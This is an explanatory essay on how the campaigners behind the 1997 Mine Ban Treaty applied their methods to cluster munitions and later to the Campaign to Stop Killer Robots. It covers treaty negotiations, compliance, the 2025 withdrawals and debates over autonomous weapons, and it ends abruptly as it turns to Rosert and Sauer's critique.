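# "Banning Landmines" (2008) and the campaign against killer robots: how the landmine campaigners applied their lessons

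## How the landmine ban was won, 1992 to 1997

Jody Williams, Stephen Goose and Mary Wareham were leaders of the campaign behind the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines. In 2008 they published *Banning Landmines*, an edited book on the treaty's first decade and on whether its method could work again. From 2012 they helped build the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets from sensor data without further human intervention.

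An antipersonnel mine is a far simpler device that explodes when a person touches it or comes near, and it can still do so decades after the war has ended. In a message to a Geneva conference in May 1996, the UN secretary-general cited an estimate of 110 million uncleared mines, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996). Angola's observer told the same meeting that mines lay in a third of his country and killed seven to ten people a day.

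### The campaign

Aid and human rights organisations working in such countries came to think clearing mines and treating the wounded would never be enough while armies kept laying more. Six of them launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. The Nobel Prize's *International Campaign to Ban Landmines* lists two human rights groups among the founders, Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch. The other four were the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, Medico International, Handicap International and the Mines Advisory Group. *Jody Williams and the campaign to ban landmines* (Peristerakis, 2019) recounts that two leaders from the founding groups, Bobby Muller and Thomas Gebauer, had asked Williams to run the campaign. She became its founding coordinator.

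The campaign and its coordinator shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Williams, 1999) explained how the campaign had worked. The coalition deliberately had no secretariat or central office, so member organisations had to find their own part in the work, and each national campaign chose the actions that suited its own politics. Members met regularly to agree on strategy and left each meeting with a plan of steps they thought they could achieve. By 1999 the coalition had more than 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries.

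Constant communication held this loose structure together. In the early years, members relied on the telephone and the fax machine, partly because people treated a fax as more urgent than a letter. Email took over only in 1996, after many campaigns in mine-affected countries had joined. Members shared their failures as well as their successes, and they often heard of developments before governments did, so diplomats began to use the coalition as a source of information. Williams rejected the popular story that email had won the ban. She attributed the close cooperation with governments mostly to face-to-face meetings, and the campaigners' credibility in those meetings to their work in the field.

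In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Maslen and Herby (1998) also describe the ICBL's part as crucial. Their support matters because a coordinator may well overrate coordination, and they watched the final negotiations as delegates of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They also describe a useful division of labour. The ICBL could criticise particular governments in public, while the ICRC, which has to stay neutral, had access to military and official circles that campaigners often lacked.

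Collins (1998), in *The Ottawa Process*, gives an example of how campaigners put pressure on the Canadian government. The foreign minister, André Ouellet, whose defence colleague was resisting him, said his "personal view" was that mines should be banned everywhere. Robert Lawson, an official in Ouellet's department, faxed a transcript of his remarks to Mines Action Canada, the national coalition. Its supporters then flooded the minister's office with congratulations on Canada's new policy.

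Of the three future editors, Williams coordinated the whole campaign and, with Shawn Roberts, wrote *After the Guns Fall Silent* (1995), a book on the long-term damage from mines. Goose worked on the legal side for Human Rights Watch and wrote an article setting out the changes it wanted governments to make to existing mine law. Wareham coordinated the United States Campaign to Ban Landmines from 1995 to 1998, according to a workshop draft by Rutherford (1999), and helped with the coalition's first web pages. A photograph in Williams's essay shows all three in Oslo in September 1997, working on responses to the draft treaty.

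### The Convention on Conventional Weapons

The law that Goose wanted to change was part of the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. In *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, describes a framework of general rules with annexed protocols, each of which restricts or bans a particular kind of weapon. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols. The five current protocols cover weapons that wound with undetectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting. Every party must agree to add a new protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*.

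The CCW takes all its decisions by consensus. A 2005 UN legal opinion, which Human Rights Watch quotes in *An Agenda for Action* (2022), defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". One state can therefore stop a proposal that all the others support. In practice, drafters have to write text that the most reluctant government will accept.

The CCW's first review conference opened in Vienna in 1995 to strengthen Protocol II, on mines. Delegates adopted a new protocol against blinding lasers that October but could not agree on mines. The United Nations report of the conference records that they postponed the subject to further sessions in Geneva in January and in April and May 1996. Nearly half of the 51 states at the last session supported a total ban, according to the Red Cross report *Third Session of the Review Conference of States Parties* (1996). On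 3 May the conference adopted Amended Protocol II, which restricted mines but did not ban them. Antipersonnel mines would have to be detectable, and mines scattered outside marked minefields would have to self-destruct after 30 days, but states had nine years from the protocol's entry into force to comply. Long-lived mines remained legal to make, export and use. The protocol also defined an antipersonnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, and the ICRC and the ICBL both wanted the word "primarily" removed.

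The amended protocol extended the rules to civil wars, and some defended it. The Arms Control Association's *Filling the Gaps in the Conventional Weapons Convention* lists it among the conference's "important improvements", while noting that it was based essentially on American proposals.

The consensus rule was only partly to blame for the missing ban, if the conference's president, the Swedish diplomat Molander, judged the delegations' views correctly. According to the United Nations record, he told the closing session that many delegations were disappointed because the text had to reflect the consensus of all the parties. He added that a growing number of states wanted a ban, but that a majority probably did not, and that many considered the mines indispensable. A majority vote in Geneva would therefore probably have failed too. Supporters of a ban needed a way to negotiate without the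 states that opposed one.

### The Ottawa Process

They had already begun to look for one. That spring the ICBL called on friendly governments to identify themselves as a bloc, and several attended a series of meetings with campaigners in Geneva. Williams remembered the first meeting as very tentative, with some campaigners worried that governments would take over the effort and weaken it. By the time the review conference closed on 3 May, Canada was ready to offer to host a larger meeting in the autumn.

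That meeting took place in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. Only states that endorsed a declaration in favour of a ban could take part in full. Maslen and Herby list 50 states as full participants and 24 as observers, a total of 74, though Human Rights Watch and others give 75. At the closing session Canada's new foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited everyone back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. The UN secretary-general, the president of the ICRC and the ICBL backed him at once. Governments had had no warning, and Williams wrote that even the truly pro-ban ones were "horrified". Collins points out that all five permanent members of the Security Council opposed this route to a ban. But the full participants had just declared themselves in favour of a ban, and they now had a deadline for acting on that declaration.

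A core group of governments then ran the process between meetings. Human Rights Watch lists its members as Canada, Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Austria circulated a first draft of the treaty within weeks. In December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban agreement "vigorously".

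Governments then discussed the draft at a series of meetings. In Vienna, 111 governments discussed what the treaty should contain from 12 to 14 February 1997. In Bonn, 121 argued over verification on 24 and 25 April. Some wanted detailed checks like those in arms control treaties. Others, closer to the ICRC's view, thought a clear prohibition mattered more. The ICRC had already reminded governments in Vienna that most states had respected older bans on particular weapons even though those bans had no verification. A conference in Johannesburg followed in May. At the Brussels conference, from 24 to 27 June, 97 of the 156 states present signed a declaration that sent Austria's third draft to a negotiating conference in Oslo and repeated the aim of signing the treaty by the end of the year.

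Only states that supported the Brussels Declaration could take part fully in Oslo and vote there. Other governments could attend as observers, along with the UN, the ICRC and the ICBL. If the participants could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide. Norway, the host, took this rule from the negotiation of the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, so it was less new than it seemed to diplomats used to disarmament talks.

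The conference opened on 1 September and ended without a vote. In *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, Velin (1997) counted 90 participants and 32 observers, and explained that the chairman, the South African ambassador Jakob Selebi, could follow the majority view instead of waiting for the last objector. A voting rule can change how people bargain even when nobody uses it, because a delegation that knows the others can outvote it has much less to gain from holding out.

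### How the American amendments failed

The entry condition did not keep every opponent out. On 18 August the White House announced that the United States would join the negotiations (statement reprinted by Disarmament Diplomacy in *US Decision to Join Ottawa Process on Landmines*, 1997). The United States came to Oslo as a full participant with a list of proposed changes.

The United States wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, where its planners relied on mines against an invasion from the North. It also wanted to keep three anti-tank systems that contained antipersonnel mines. The draft treaty allowed anti-tank mines to have "anti-handling devices", which go off when someone tampers with the mine, if they were attached to the mine or placed under it. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* describes the American proposal to add "or near", which would have let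 the antipersonnel mines scattered around an anti-tank mine count as permitted devices. One negotiator told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

Under the rules, each of these changes needed support from two thirds of the participants, about 60 states. Australia, Germany and Spain were open to some of them, but the African participants, about a third of the total, were not. Several came from badly mined countries such as Angola and Mozambique. By staying united, the African states made a two-thirds majority for the American proposals impossible. Velin also heard a more tactical argument in the corridors, that China and Russia would stay away from any unambiguous ban, so a weaker text might gain one great power at most.

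In the last days the United States gave up the Korean exception and asked for a nine-year delay before some of the obligations took effect, which would have let it keep stockpiling mines in Korea. Canada wavered. Its prime minister telephoned President Clinton late at night to discuss dropping every American demand except a long delay, and its delegation supported giving the Americans an extra 24 hours. Valerie Warmington, who chaired Mines Action Canada, was on the delegation. According to Collins, she alerted her colleagues in Ottawa, who put out a press release accusing their own government of selling out. Other participants would not accept the delay either, and the United States withdrew rather than force a vote it knew it would lose. Peace Magazine reports that delegates then adopted the treaty in less than half an hour. The formal date of adoption is 18 September 1997.

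Besides the rules and the campaigning, Maslen and Herby credit Selebi's skill as chair and the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, neither of which a later campaign could plan for. Diana had taken up the cause of mine victims and died the day before the conference opened.

### What the treaty requires, and who stayed out

States signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. Some accounts, including Peristerakis's, give the number of signatories as 122, but the dated list in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* shows 121 for those two days. The higher figure probably includes Kenya, which became the 122nd signatory on 5 December.

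Each party agrees "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. The definition drops the word "primarily" and covers any mine designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal, even with anti-handling devices. A party must destroy its stockpile within four years, except for the minimum it needs to train deminers, and must clear the mines in its territory within ten years, though the other parties can grant extensions. Parties "in a position to do so" must help with clearance and the care of victims. The ICBL got survivors' social and economic reintegration added to that duty.

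The treaty's verification rules ended up fairly light. Parties report every year on their stocks and mined areas, and a majority of them can send a fact-finding mission to a state they suspect of violating the treaty. The treaty allows no reservations. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, after 40 states had ratified it.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and the two Koreas have never joined the treaty. Many of the main producers and users of mines are therefore outside it, which was the drawback of negotiating without them. Selebi accepted this openly, according to the Mail & Guardian: "What was important to us was a good treaty, not numbers."

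A party can leave the treaty on six months' notice, but if it is at war when that period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave this way. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, citing the general law of treaties, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank.

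## The 2008 book and the lessons its authors drew

*Banning Landmines* (Williams, Wareham and Goose, 2008) reviewed the Mine Ban Treaty nine years after it came into force. Archbishop Desmond Tutu wrote the foreword, and campaigners, diplomats, mine survivors and arms experts wrote the sixteen chapters. The first part covers how governments had carried out the treaty by clearing land, helping survivors, and persuading more states and armed groups to accept the ban. In the second part, on other causes, Goose wrote about cluster munitions, Jerry White and Kristen Young about the UN convention on disability rights, and Williams about human security, the idea that security policy should protect people as well as states. No chapter is about autonomous weapons, and the campaign against them began four years later.

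Many of the contributors were judging their own work. Root (2009) reviewed the book for a University of Denver journal in *Rebecca Root on Banning Landmines*, and later writers on arms control have used the book as a source. *Anti-Vehicle Landmine Restrictions* (Clarke, 2017), a paper for the Canadian Forces College, cites it on the treaty's early years, including the fall in the use of antipersonnel mines, and on the campaign's decision to address only those mines.

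### Monitoring and compliance

The treaty has no inspectorate and relies on governments to report on themselves. The ICBL therefore created its own research project, Landmine Monitor, which has published a report every year since 1999. Wareham coordinated the project in its early years and wrote the book's chapter on it, "Evidence-based advocacy".

The Monitor's researchers compare what governments declare with other evidence, such as press reports and social media. They cover every stage from production to the care of survivors, and they include armed groups and states that never joined the treaty. They released the 2025 edition in Geneva on the day the treaty's members began their annual meeting there, so diplomats had new findings to respond to.

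Landmine Monitor uses its list of mine producers to put pressure on governments. Landmine Monitor (2025) named twelve countries, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing antipersonnel mines. The other eight were listed because they had not promised never to do so, which gives a government that has merely stopped production a reason to make a formal commitment.

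The Monitor has published plenty of bad news, even though a campaign that monitors its own treaty has an interest in reporting success. The 2025 edition reported signs that Ukraine, a treaty member, was using mines. It also recorded that members had missed their goal of finishing all clearance by 2025.

Goose's chapter on compliance is titled "Goodwill yields good results". Under cooperative compliance, the treaty's members treat a breach as a problem to solve together before they treat it as an offence, and the treaty commits them to work "in a spirit of cooperation". A government that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation through the UN secretary-general before the members consider a fact-finding mission. The treaty has no automatic penalties.

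This has mostly worked for stockpiles. According to Landmine Monitor, 94 member states had finished destroying their stocks by late 2025, more than 55 million mines in total. Only Greece and Ukraine had missed their deadlines and still held mines. Greece's deadline passed on 1 March 2008, the month the book came out. Greece did not begin sending its mines to Croatia for destruction until 2024, and the work paused the next year.

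The results for clearance are weaker. The treaty gives members ten years to clear their mines, but 26 of the 32 members with current deadlines had been clearing mines for 20 years or more, and 13 asked for further extensions in 2025. Some of the delay comes from war or lack of money. Extensions keep poor countries inside the treaty, but they also weaken the original deadline. Goodwill is of little help when one member accuses another of laying new mines, as Thailand did in July 2025 when it accused Cambodia, which denied it.

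### Whether the method could work again

Williams and Goose co-wrote the chapter on whether the Ottawa Process was "a lasting model", and each also discussed the question elsewhere. Williams's 1999 essay stressed the importance of the period after the Cold War, according to the online bibliography civilresistance.info. This suggests the success would be hard to repeat, because later campaigners could copy the coalition's structure but could not recreate the conditions of that period.

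Goose answered this objection at a Harvard panel in 2018. He said people had first told the campaigners that a ban was impossible, and afterwards that it was "a one-off". Harvard Gazette's *One win against weapons could fuel another* records his account of the method. Civil society starts by declaring a level of harm intolerable, then looks for allies among sympathetic governments, the Red Cross and UN agencies. The campaigners and a core group of governments work as partners, and in the landmine case they "spoke every day". The campaign states its aim in a short phrase. Goose replied to the sceptics that the same approach had produced a ban on cluster munitions.

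Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, told the same audience that her group was following the landmine model. Although 122 states adopted that treaty, the United States, Russia and China refused to join. The method can evidently produce more than one treaty. It is harder to tell whether those treaties change what the most heavily armed states do. That depends on how much a ban influences governments that have not accepted it.

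Peter Herby and Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC wrote the book's chapter on how such norms form. In 1997, the ICRC had already pointed to older weapons bans that most states obeyed without verification. Campaigners attribute such restraint to stigma, the disapproval attached to a banned weapon, and say this stigma affects even states outside the treaty.

Like antipersonnel mines, anti-vehicle mines kill civilians long after a war. Clarke describes a vehicle that hit one in Cambodia in November 2010 while carrying farm workers and children home. All 13 passengers died. Yet CCW members failed to agree on even modest limits at their review conferences in 2001 and 2006. Clarke names China, Russia and Pakistan among the states that blocked these limits. After the second failure, 25 states, including the United States, announced voluntary limits.

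Clarke blames the difficulty of restricting weapons already in service, the lack of interest from civil society, and the absence of a taboo. The first cannot explain why anti-vehicle mines fared differently from antipersonnel mines, which armies were also using when the campaign began. The other two fit the campaigners' account better. But anti-vehicle mines also never had an Ottawa Process, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of stigma from that of the consensus rule.

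John Borrie, a former New Zealand disarmament diplomat, contributed the chapter on disarmament practice. At the UN's disarmament research institute, he led a project called Disarmament as Humanitarian Action. This approach, now usually called humanitarian disarmament, means making weapons treaties to prevent and repair harm to people rather than to balance military power. In *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the cluster munitions ban, Borrie (2009) wrote that events had vindicated some of the project's ideas. He considered the independent research funded by Norway and other governments important because it helped change how diplomats discussed the weapon. Norway also funded his book, as he acknowledged.

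### The Oslo Process

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens and scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Borrie describes a French artillery shell that held 63 of them and covered at least 10,000 square metres. Those that fail to explode stay on the ground and act much like mines.

Goose's chapter on cluster munitions, "Cluster munitions in the crosshairs", came out while governments were still negotiating a treaty. In November 2006, a few months after the war in Lebanon had left large numbers of unexploded submunitions there, the CCW's review conference could not agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions. Norway instead invited willing governments to Oslo, where 46 states committed in February 2007 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". After further conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington,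 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008.

Much of the process to ban cluster munitions closely followed the Ottawa Process. The organisers again set a deadline, worked outside the UN and required states to endorse a declaration before they could negotiate. Norway, Austria, Ireland and Mexico, which had belonged to the landmine core group, joined a new one with New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See. The ICBL's counterpart was the Cluster Munition Coalition, which Goose helped to lead. The United States, Russia and China stayed out again.

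Defining what to ban was harder for cluster munitions than it had been for landmines. The landmine campaigners had wanted every antipersonnel mine banned, but governments could use the phrase "unacceptable harm" to argue that their own cluster munitions were acceptable. The final text bans the whole category, with a narrow exemption for weapons that hold fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must weigh more than four kilograms, detect and engage a single target, and have electronic systems to destroy and deactivate itself. Negotiators in 2008 therefore counted a submunition's ability to find its own target in its favour.

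The new convention also has stronger duties towards victims than the Mine Ban Treaty. In return, as a concession to American allies, it lets members take part in military operations with states that still use cluster munitions, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not expressly allow. When France signed, it withdrew the shell that Borrie described, so the convention removed weapons from at least one major army. Like the Mine Ban Treaty, though, it allows members to leave, and Lithuania did so in March 2025.

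### The ban's record since 1999

Goose put the toll from mines in the 1990s at more than 20,000 people killed or injured a year. The latest Landmine Monitor, published in November 2026, records at least 6,929 casualties in 2025 from mines and other explosives left behind by war. The Mines Advisory Group's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports a 10 percent rise from the previous year. The 2025 total was the highest since 2020.

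The older figure is an estimate and the newer one counts only recorded cases, so the real fall may be smaller than it looks. According to Common Dreams, the Monitor recorded 165,724 casualties from 1999 to 2024. That is about 6,400 a year, so by this measure 2025 was worse than the average year under the treaty.

Much of the harm occurs in countries that never joined the ban. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (ABC News, 2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria in 2025, together half the total. In Syria, people were returning to mined areas after the fall of the Assad government, so the rise there is weak evidence of whether armies still respect the ban. Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines, as opposed to improvised ones, are a more direct sign, and they tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540.

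The number of governments using mines has grown too. For the year to October 2016, Clarke named only Myanmar, Syria and North Korea. The 2026 Monitor reports new use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in twelve countries. Russia has laid mines extensively in Ukraine since invading in 2022. Ukraine belongs to the treaty, unlike the three governments Clarke named.

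### The withdrawals

No state had ever left the treaty before five gave notice in 2025. The Baltic states filed theirs on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). All five withdrawals have now taken effect. Membership had reached 166 by the end of 2025 and now stands at 162, since these five left and Lebanon joined. All five had joined late, the Baltic states between 2003 and 2005 and Finland and Poland in 2012.

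The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had explained their reasons in a joint statement, which the Polish Ministry of National Defence published in March 2025. They wrote that Russia's aggression had made their region far more dangerous since they ratified the treaty, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border. They did not argue that the ban had been a mistake in 1997, and they promised to keep to humanitarian law and to protect civilians.

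Three of the five, Finland, Lithuania and Poland, have gone beyond keeping the option open and indicated that they will produce antipersonnel mines, and Poland has spoken of needing a million, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide by FCNL, an American Quaker lobbying group that supports the ban.

The ICBL answered that governments must speak out for the treaty and prevent further departures. In its Landmine Monitor (2025) press release, a spokeswoman said, "Turning back is not an option; we have come too far", and added that the human cost was too high. This restates the humanitarian case for the ban, but the ministers had argued on military grounds, citing a neighbour that uses mines and never joined the treaty.

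Clarke had described that problem in 2017, noting that a government has little reason to give up a weapon while its likely enemies keep theirs. The problem is worst for members that border a hostile state outside the treaty. But Lebanon joined even though Israel, with which it has repeatedly been at war, has not.

Ukraine's case does more damage to the treaty's rules, because its government claims that it can suspend its obligations while it fights an international war, an option the treaty does not provide. Landmine Monitor calls this unlawful, and the treaty's text supports that view. The rule that delays a withdrawal until a war ends would be pointless if a government could suspend the treaty instead. Ukraine has also received antipersonnel mines from the United States, which announced two transfers in late 2024.

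The Biden administration broke a 1992 American export moratorium with those transfers, having restricted American use of the mines to the Korean peninsula in 2022. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, counts seven American landmine policies since 1996. Even so, FCNL dates the last large confirmed American use of antipersonnel mines to 1991, in Iraq and Kuwait. Campaigners can cite this as evidence that stigma restrains states outside the treaty, but the United States has also fought few wars since then in which it needed to hold ground against a large army.

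That restraint now has less support in official policy. In an internal Department of War memorandum of 2 December 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the Biden-era rules and called mines a "force multiplier". He ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days and issued rules that apply until he signs one. These rules have no geographic limits and allow regional commanders to authorise the use of mines in major conflicts or other exceptional circumstances.

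American forces still may not use long-lived mines. Every mine they activate must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. FCNL doubts that such devices are reliable, citing a finding by Congress's audit office that those used in the Gulf War failed 150 times as often as the Pentagon had reported. Hegseth's rules refer to Amended Protocol II, the 1996 compromise that campaigners rejected as too weak, but go somewhat further by requiring every mine to self-destruct.

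## The killer robots campaign and its critics, 2012 to 2020

### From New York to London

Academics had tried to draw attention to autonomous weapons before the landmine campaigners took up the issue. Four of them founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009. One of them, Noel Sharkey, later said the work had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel". According to the politics blog Duck of Minerva, the British group Article 36 became the first non-governmental organisation to suggest an outright ban in April 2012.

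That October, Human Rights Watch invited about a dozen activists to New York. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* lists the seven organisations they represented: Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Article 36, IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and Mines Action Canada, which had pressed its own government hard over landmines. The seven agreed to set up a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and act as its steering committee.

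The three editors of *Banning Landmines* all had leading roles in the campaign against killer robots. Wareham, of Human Rights Watch, coordinated it from the start, and Goose directed Human Rights Watch's arms division. Williams, who chaired the Nobel Women's Initiative, had learned of the research into autonomous weapons while writing an article about drones, and said the research horrified her.

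On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report calling for a pre-emptive ban. The report's two main arguments were that machines would lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians, and that it would be so hard to hold anyone responsible for the deaths they caused that the law would lose some of its power to deter (Human Rights Watch, 2012).

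Two days later the Pentagon issued the first government policy on such weapons. Goose took it to mean that the United States would not acquire them for five to ten years unless senior officials made an exception. The United States has since said the policy "neither encourages nor prohibits" their development, which is a much weaker commitment.

About 65 people from 30 groups met in London on 22 April 2013, the day before the campaign's public launch. Wareham (2013) recorded the speeches in *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. Williams reminded the audience that the ICBL had held its first conference in London twenty years earlier. She said people had called a landmine ban "impossible" and were now calling autonomous weapons "inevitable". She expected the new ban to be harder to win.

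The coalition had 48 member organisations in 23 countries by the end of that year. When Wareham handed over to the campaign's staff in March 2021, it had 172 members in 62 countries.

### What the campaigners copied

In *Passing the Baton*, Wareham wrote that the founders had been confident in their "tried and tested methodology". Much of it came directly from the landmine campaign. Like that campaign, the coalition was an umbrella for national campaigns that each worked in their own way. Goose told the London meeting that one lesson from earlier campaigns was "you never meet just to meet", and that the steering committee would turn the day's ideas into a detailed work plan. He also wanted the same kinds of partners as before.

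The campaign made a simple demand for a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Most people at the London communications workshop liked the name "Stop Killer Robots" because it was confrontational and got attention.

Campaigners again based their lobbying on research. A workshop on the subject concluded that "quality is important, but so is quantity", since having more reports than their opponents could help them win the argument. Human Rights Watch supplied many of the reports, including *Making the Case*, a 49-page response to 16 arguments against a ban, published in December 2016 (Human Rights Watch, 2016). These reports had to rely on arguments about what future machines would do, whereas landmine researchers had counted patients in field hospitals.

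The legal arguments came from the laws of war, as they had for mines. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit*, Bonnie Docherty and Matthew Griechen explain two of the rules. Soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants, which can depend on reading a face or tone of voice when fighters wear no uniform. Soldiers must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Docherty and Griechen argue that machines could not make these judgements because programmers cannot foresee every situation.

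Campaigners also cite the Martens Clause, an old provision that protects people under "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a weapon. They point to a 2018 survey in 26 countries as evidence of public conscience, in which more than 60 percent of respondents opposed killer robots.

The CCW became the main forum for talks, although the London meeting had left the choice open. A UN investigator, Christof Heyns, first brought the subject to the Human Rights Council in May 2013. Twenty states spoke, and only Britain publicly opposed a ban. That November the CCW's members agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts in 2014. Any member could have blocked the decision, and campaigners in the room applauded when it passed. After three rounds of informal talks, the CCW created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017.

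Brian Wood of Amnesty International had warned the London meeting to be careful with comparisons. He said dozens of countries had made landmines, but only a few were developing autonomous weapons, and he named the United States, Israel, Russia, China and South Korea. He asked how campaigners could persuade those states to ban what they were trying to build, and thought a process outside the UN "could be very difficult" for the same reason. The landmine campaigners had succeeded by going ahead without the great powers, but if only those powers and a few other states have a weapon, a treaty without them restrains almost nobody at first.

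### A ban before the weapon

The ICBL had sought to ban a weapon that was already maiming people, while the new campaign wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies had them. Goose called this "both a disadvantage and a big advantage". No government had yet committed itself to the weapons, and he thought a ban would be almost impossible once armies had spent heavily on them and built their plans around them.

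His precedent was the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind permanently. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) uses it to answer the worry that a ban would hold back useful technology, since surgeons still use lasers to operate on eyes and armies still aim lasers at equipment. The report concedes that blinding lasers are a narrower class than autonomous weapons. An army could give them up and keep all its other lasers, whereas engineers could add autonomy to almost any weapon.

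### Three objections from 2017

The political scientists Horowitz and Macdonald agreed in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (2017) that the campaign resembled the ICBL in its leadership, publicity, legal arguments and use of the UN. But they expected a ban to be harder to achieve, and gave three reasons.

Nobody agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. A broad definition could include some guided missiles, which arguably choose their own targets after launch, while the British government counted only machines with advanced cognitive abilities. States had agreed to ban landmines first and settled the definition later, but Horowitz and Macdonald thought that would not work for such a broad category. They thought demanding "meaningful human control", the campaigners' standard for how much a person must understand and decide about an attack, would not work either, because governments would argue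 about the word "meaningful".

This objection still holds in 2026. Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) reports that the United States speaks of "appropriate levels" of human judgement, while France insists on keeping a human in the decision-making loop. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, an expert it quotes, counts even the antipersonnel mine as an autonomous weapon, since it explodes when someone steps on it. Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* had earlier classed mines as "automatic" rather than autonomous.

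Horowitz and Macdonald also pointed out that the campaign had no victims to show, because autonomous weapons had not injured anyone. Photographs of people injured by mines had shamed governments into acting and supported the legal case. Autonomous weapons might save some civilians if they were accurate and never acted from tiredness or revenge.

Reports from Ukraine have since weakened this objection. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier in which drones attacked everything they found in a chosen area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, probably the first people to die in this way. But Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the claim to Kokhanovskyy alone. Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially says Ukraine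 does not field such systems.

Other accounts suggest that full autonomy was rare, if it existed at all. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes AI doing separate jobs, such as recognising targets or steering a drone over the last stretch of its flight. The systems it covers typically did not find, select and attack a target entirely by themselves.

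Better evidence comes from the Zaporizhzhia region, where a Russian drone killed three civilians in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, forensic analysis showed that the drone flew without a link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter. The drone may therefore have killed them through a flying error, which can also happen with a conventional missile, rather than because its AI chose them as targets.

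Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues from the case that the law has a gap, much as *Losing Humanity* had predicted. International criminal law generally requires intent, but these operators had chosen a kind of target and not the people who died. Some lawyers reply that commanders remain responsible for any weapon they launch. That position is easier to defend when a commander can predict what the weapon will do.

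Campaigners can therefore point to victims now, but the weapon's role is harder to identify than it was with the mine victims who helped the ICBL. A doctor can often recognise a mine injury, whereas in this case investigators had to examine the wreckage to learn that AI had guided the drone.

The third reason was military value, which Horowitz and Macdonald considered potentially the most important. By the 1990s, they argued, armies had newer ways of protecting borders and slowing troops, so they could do without mines. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, might defeat swarms of missiles, react faster than people and keep fighting when radio links failed, and a state that renounced them could face an enemy that had not.

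The campaign's critics probably overstated how ready armies were to give up mines, which many delegations still defended in 1996. But the war in Ukraine has strengthened the rest of their argument. Jamming regularly cuts the link between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish an attack alone has an obvious advantage.

Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes a Ukrainian developer who said both armies already had the capability but did not use it widely. Ukraine's former commander, Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, said his country must win the race for autonomy by 2027. A Ukrainian drone specialist cited in The Strategist says new Russian strike drones recognise targets and guide themselves in the final approach.

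### Lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons compared

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that the campaigners had relied too heavily on methods designed for other weapons. Both were sympathetic to the campaign, and Sauer was a member of ICRAC, one of its founding organisations.

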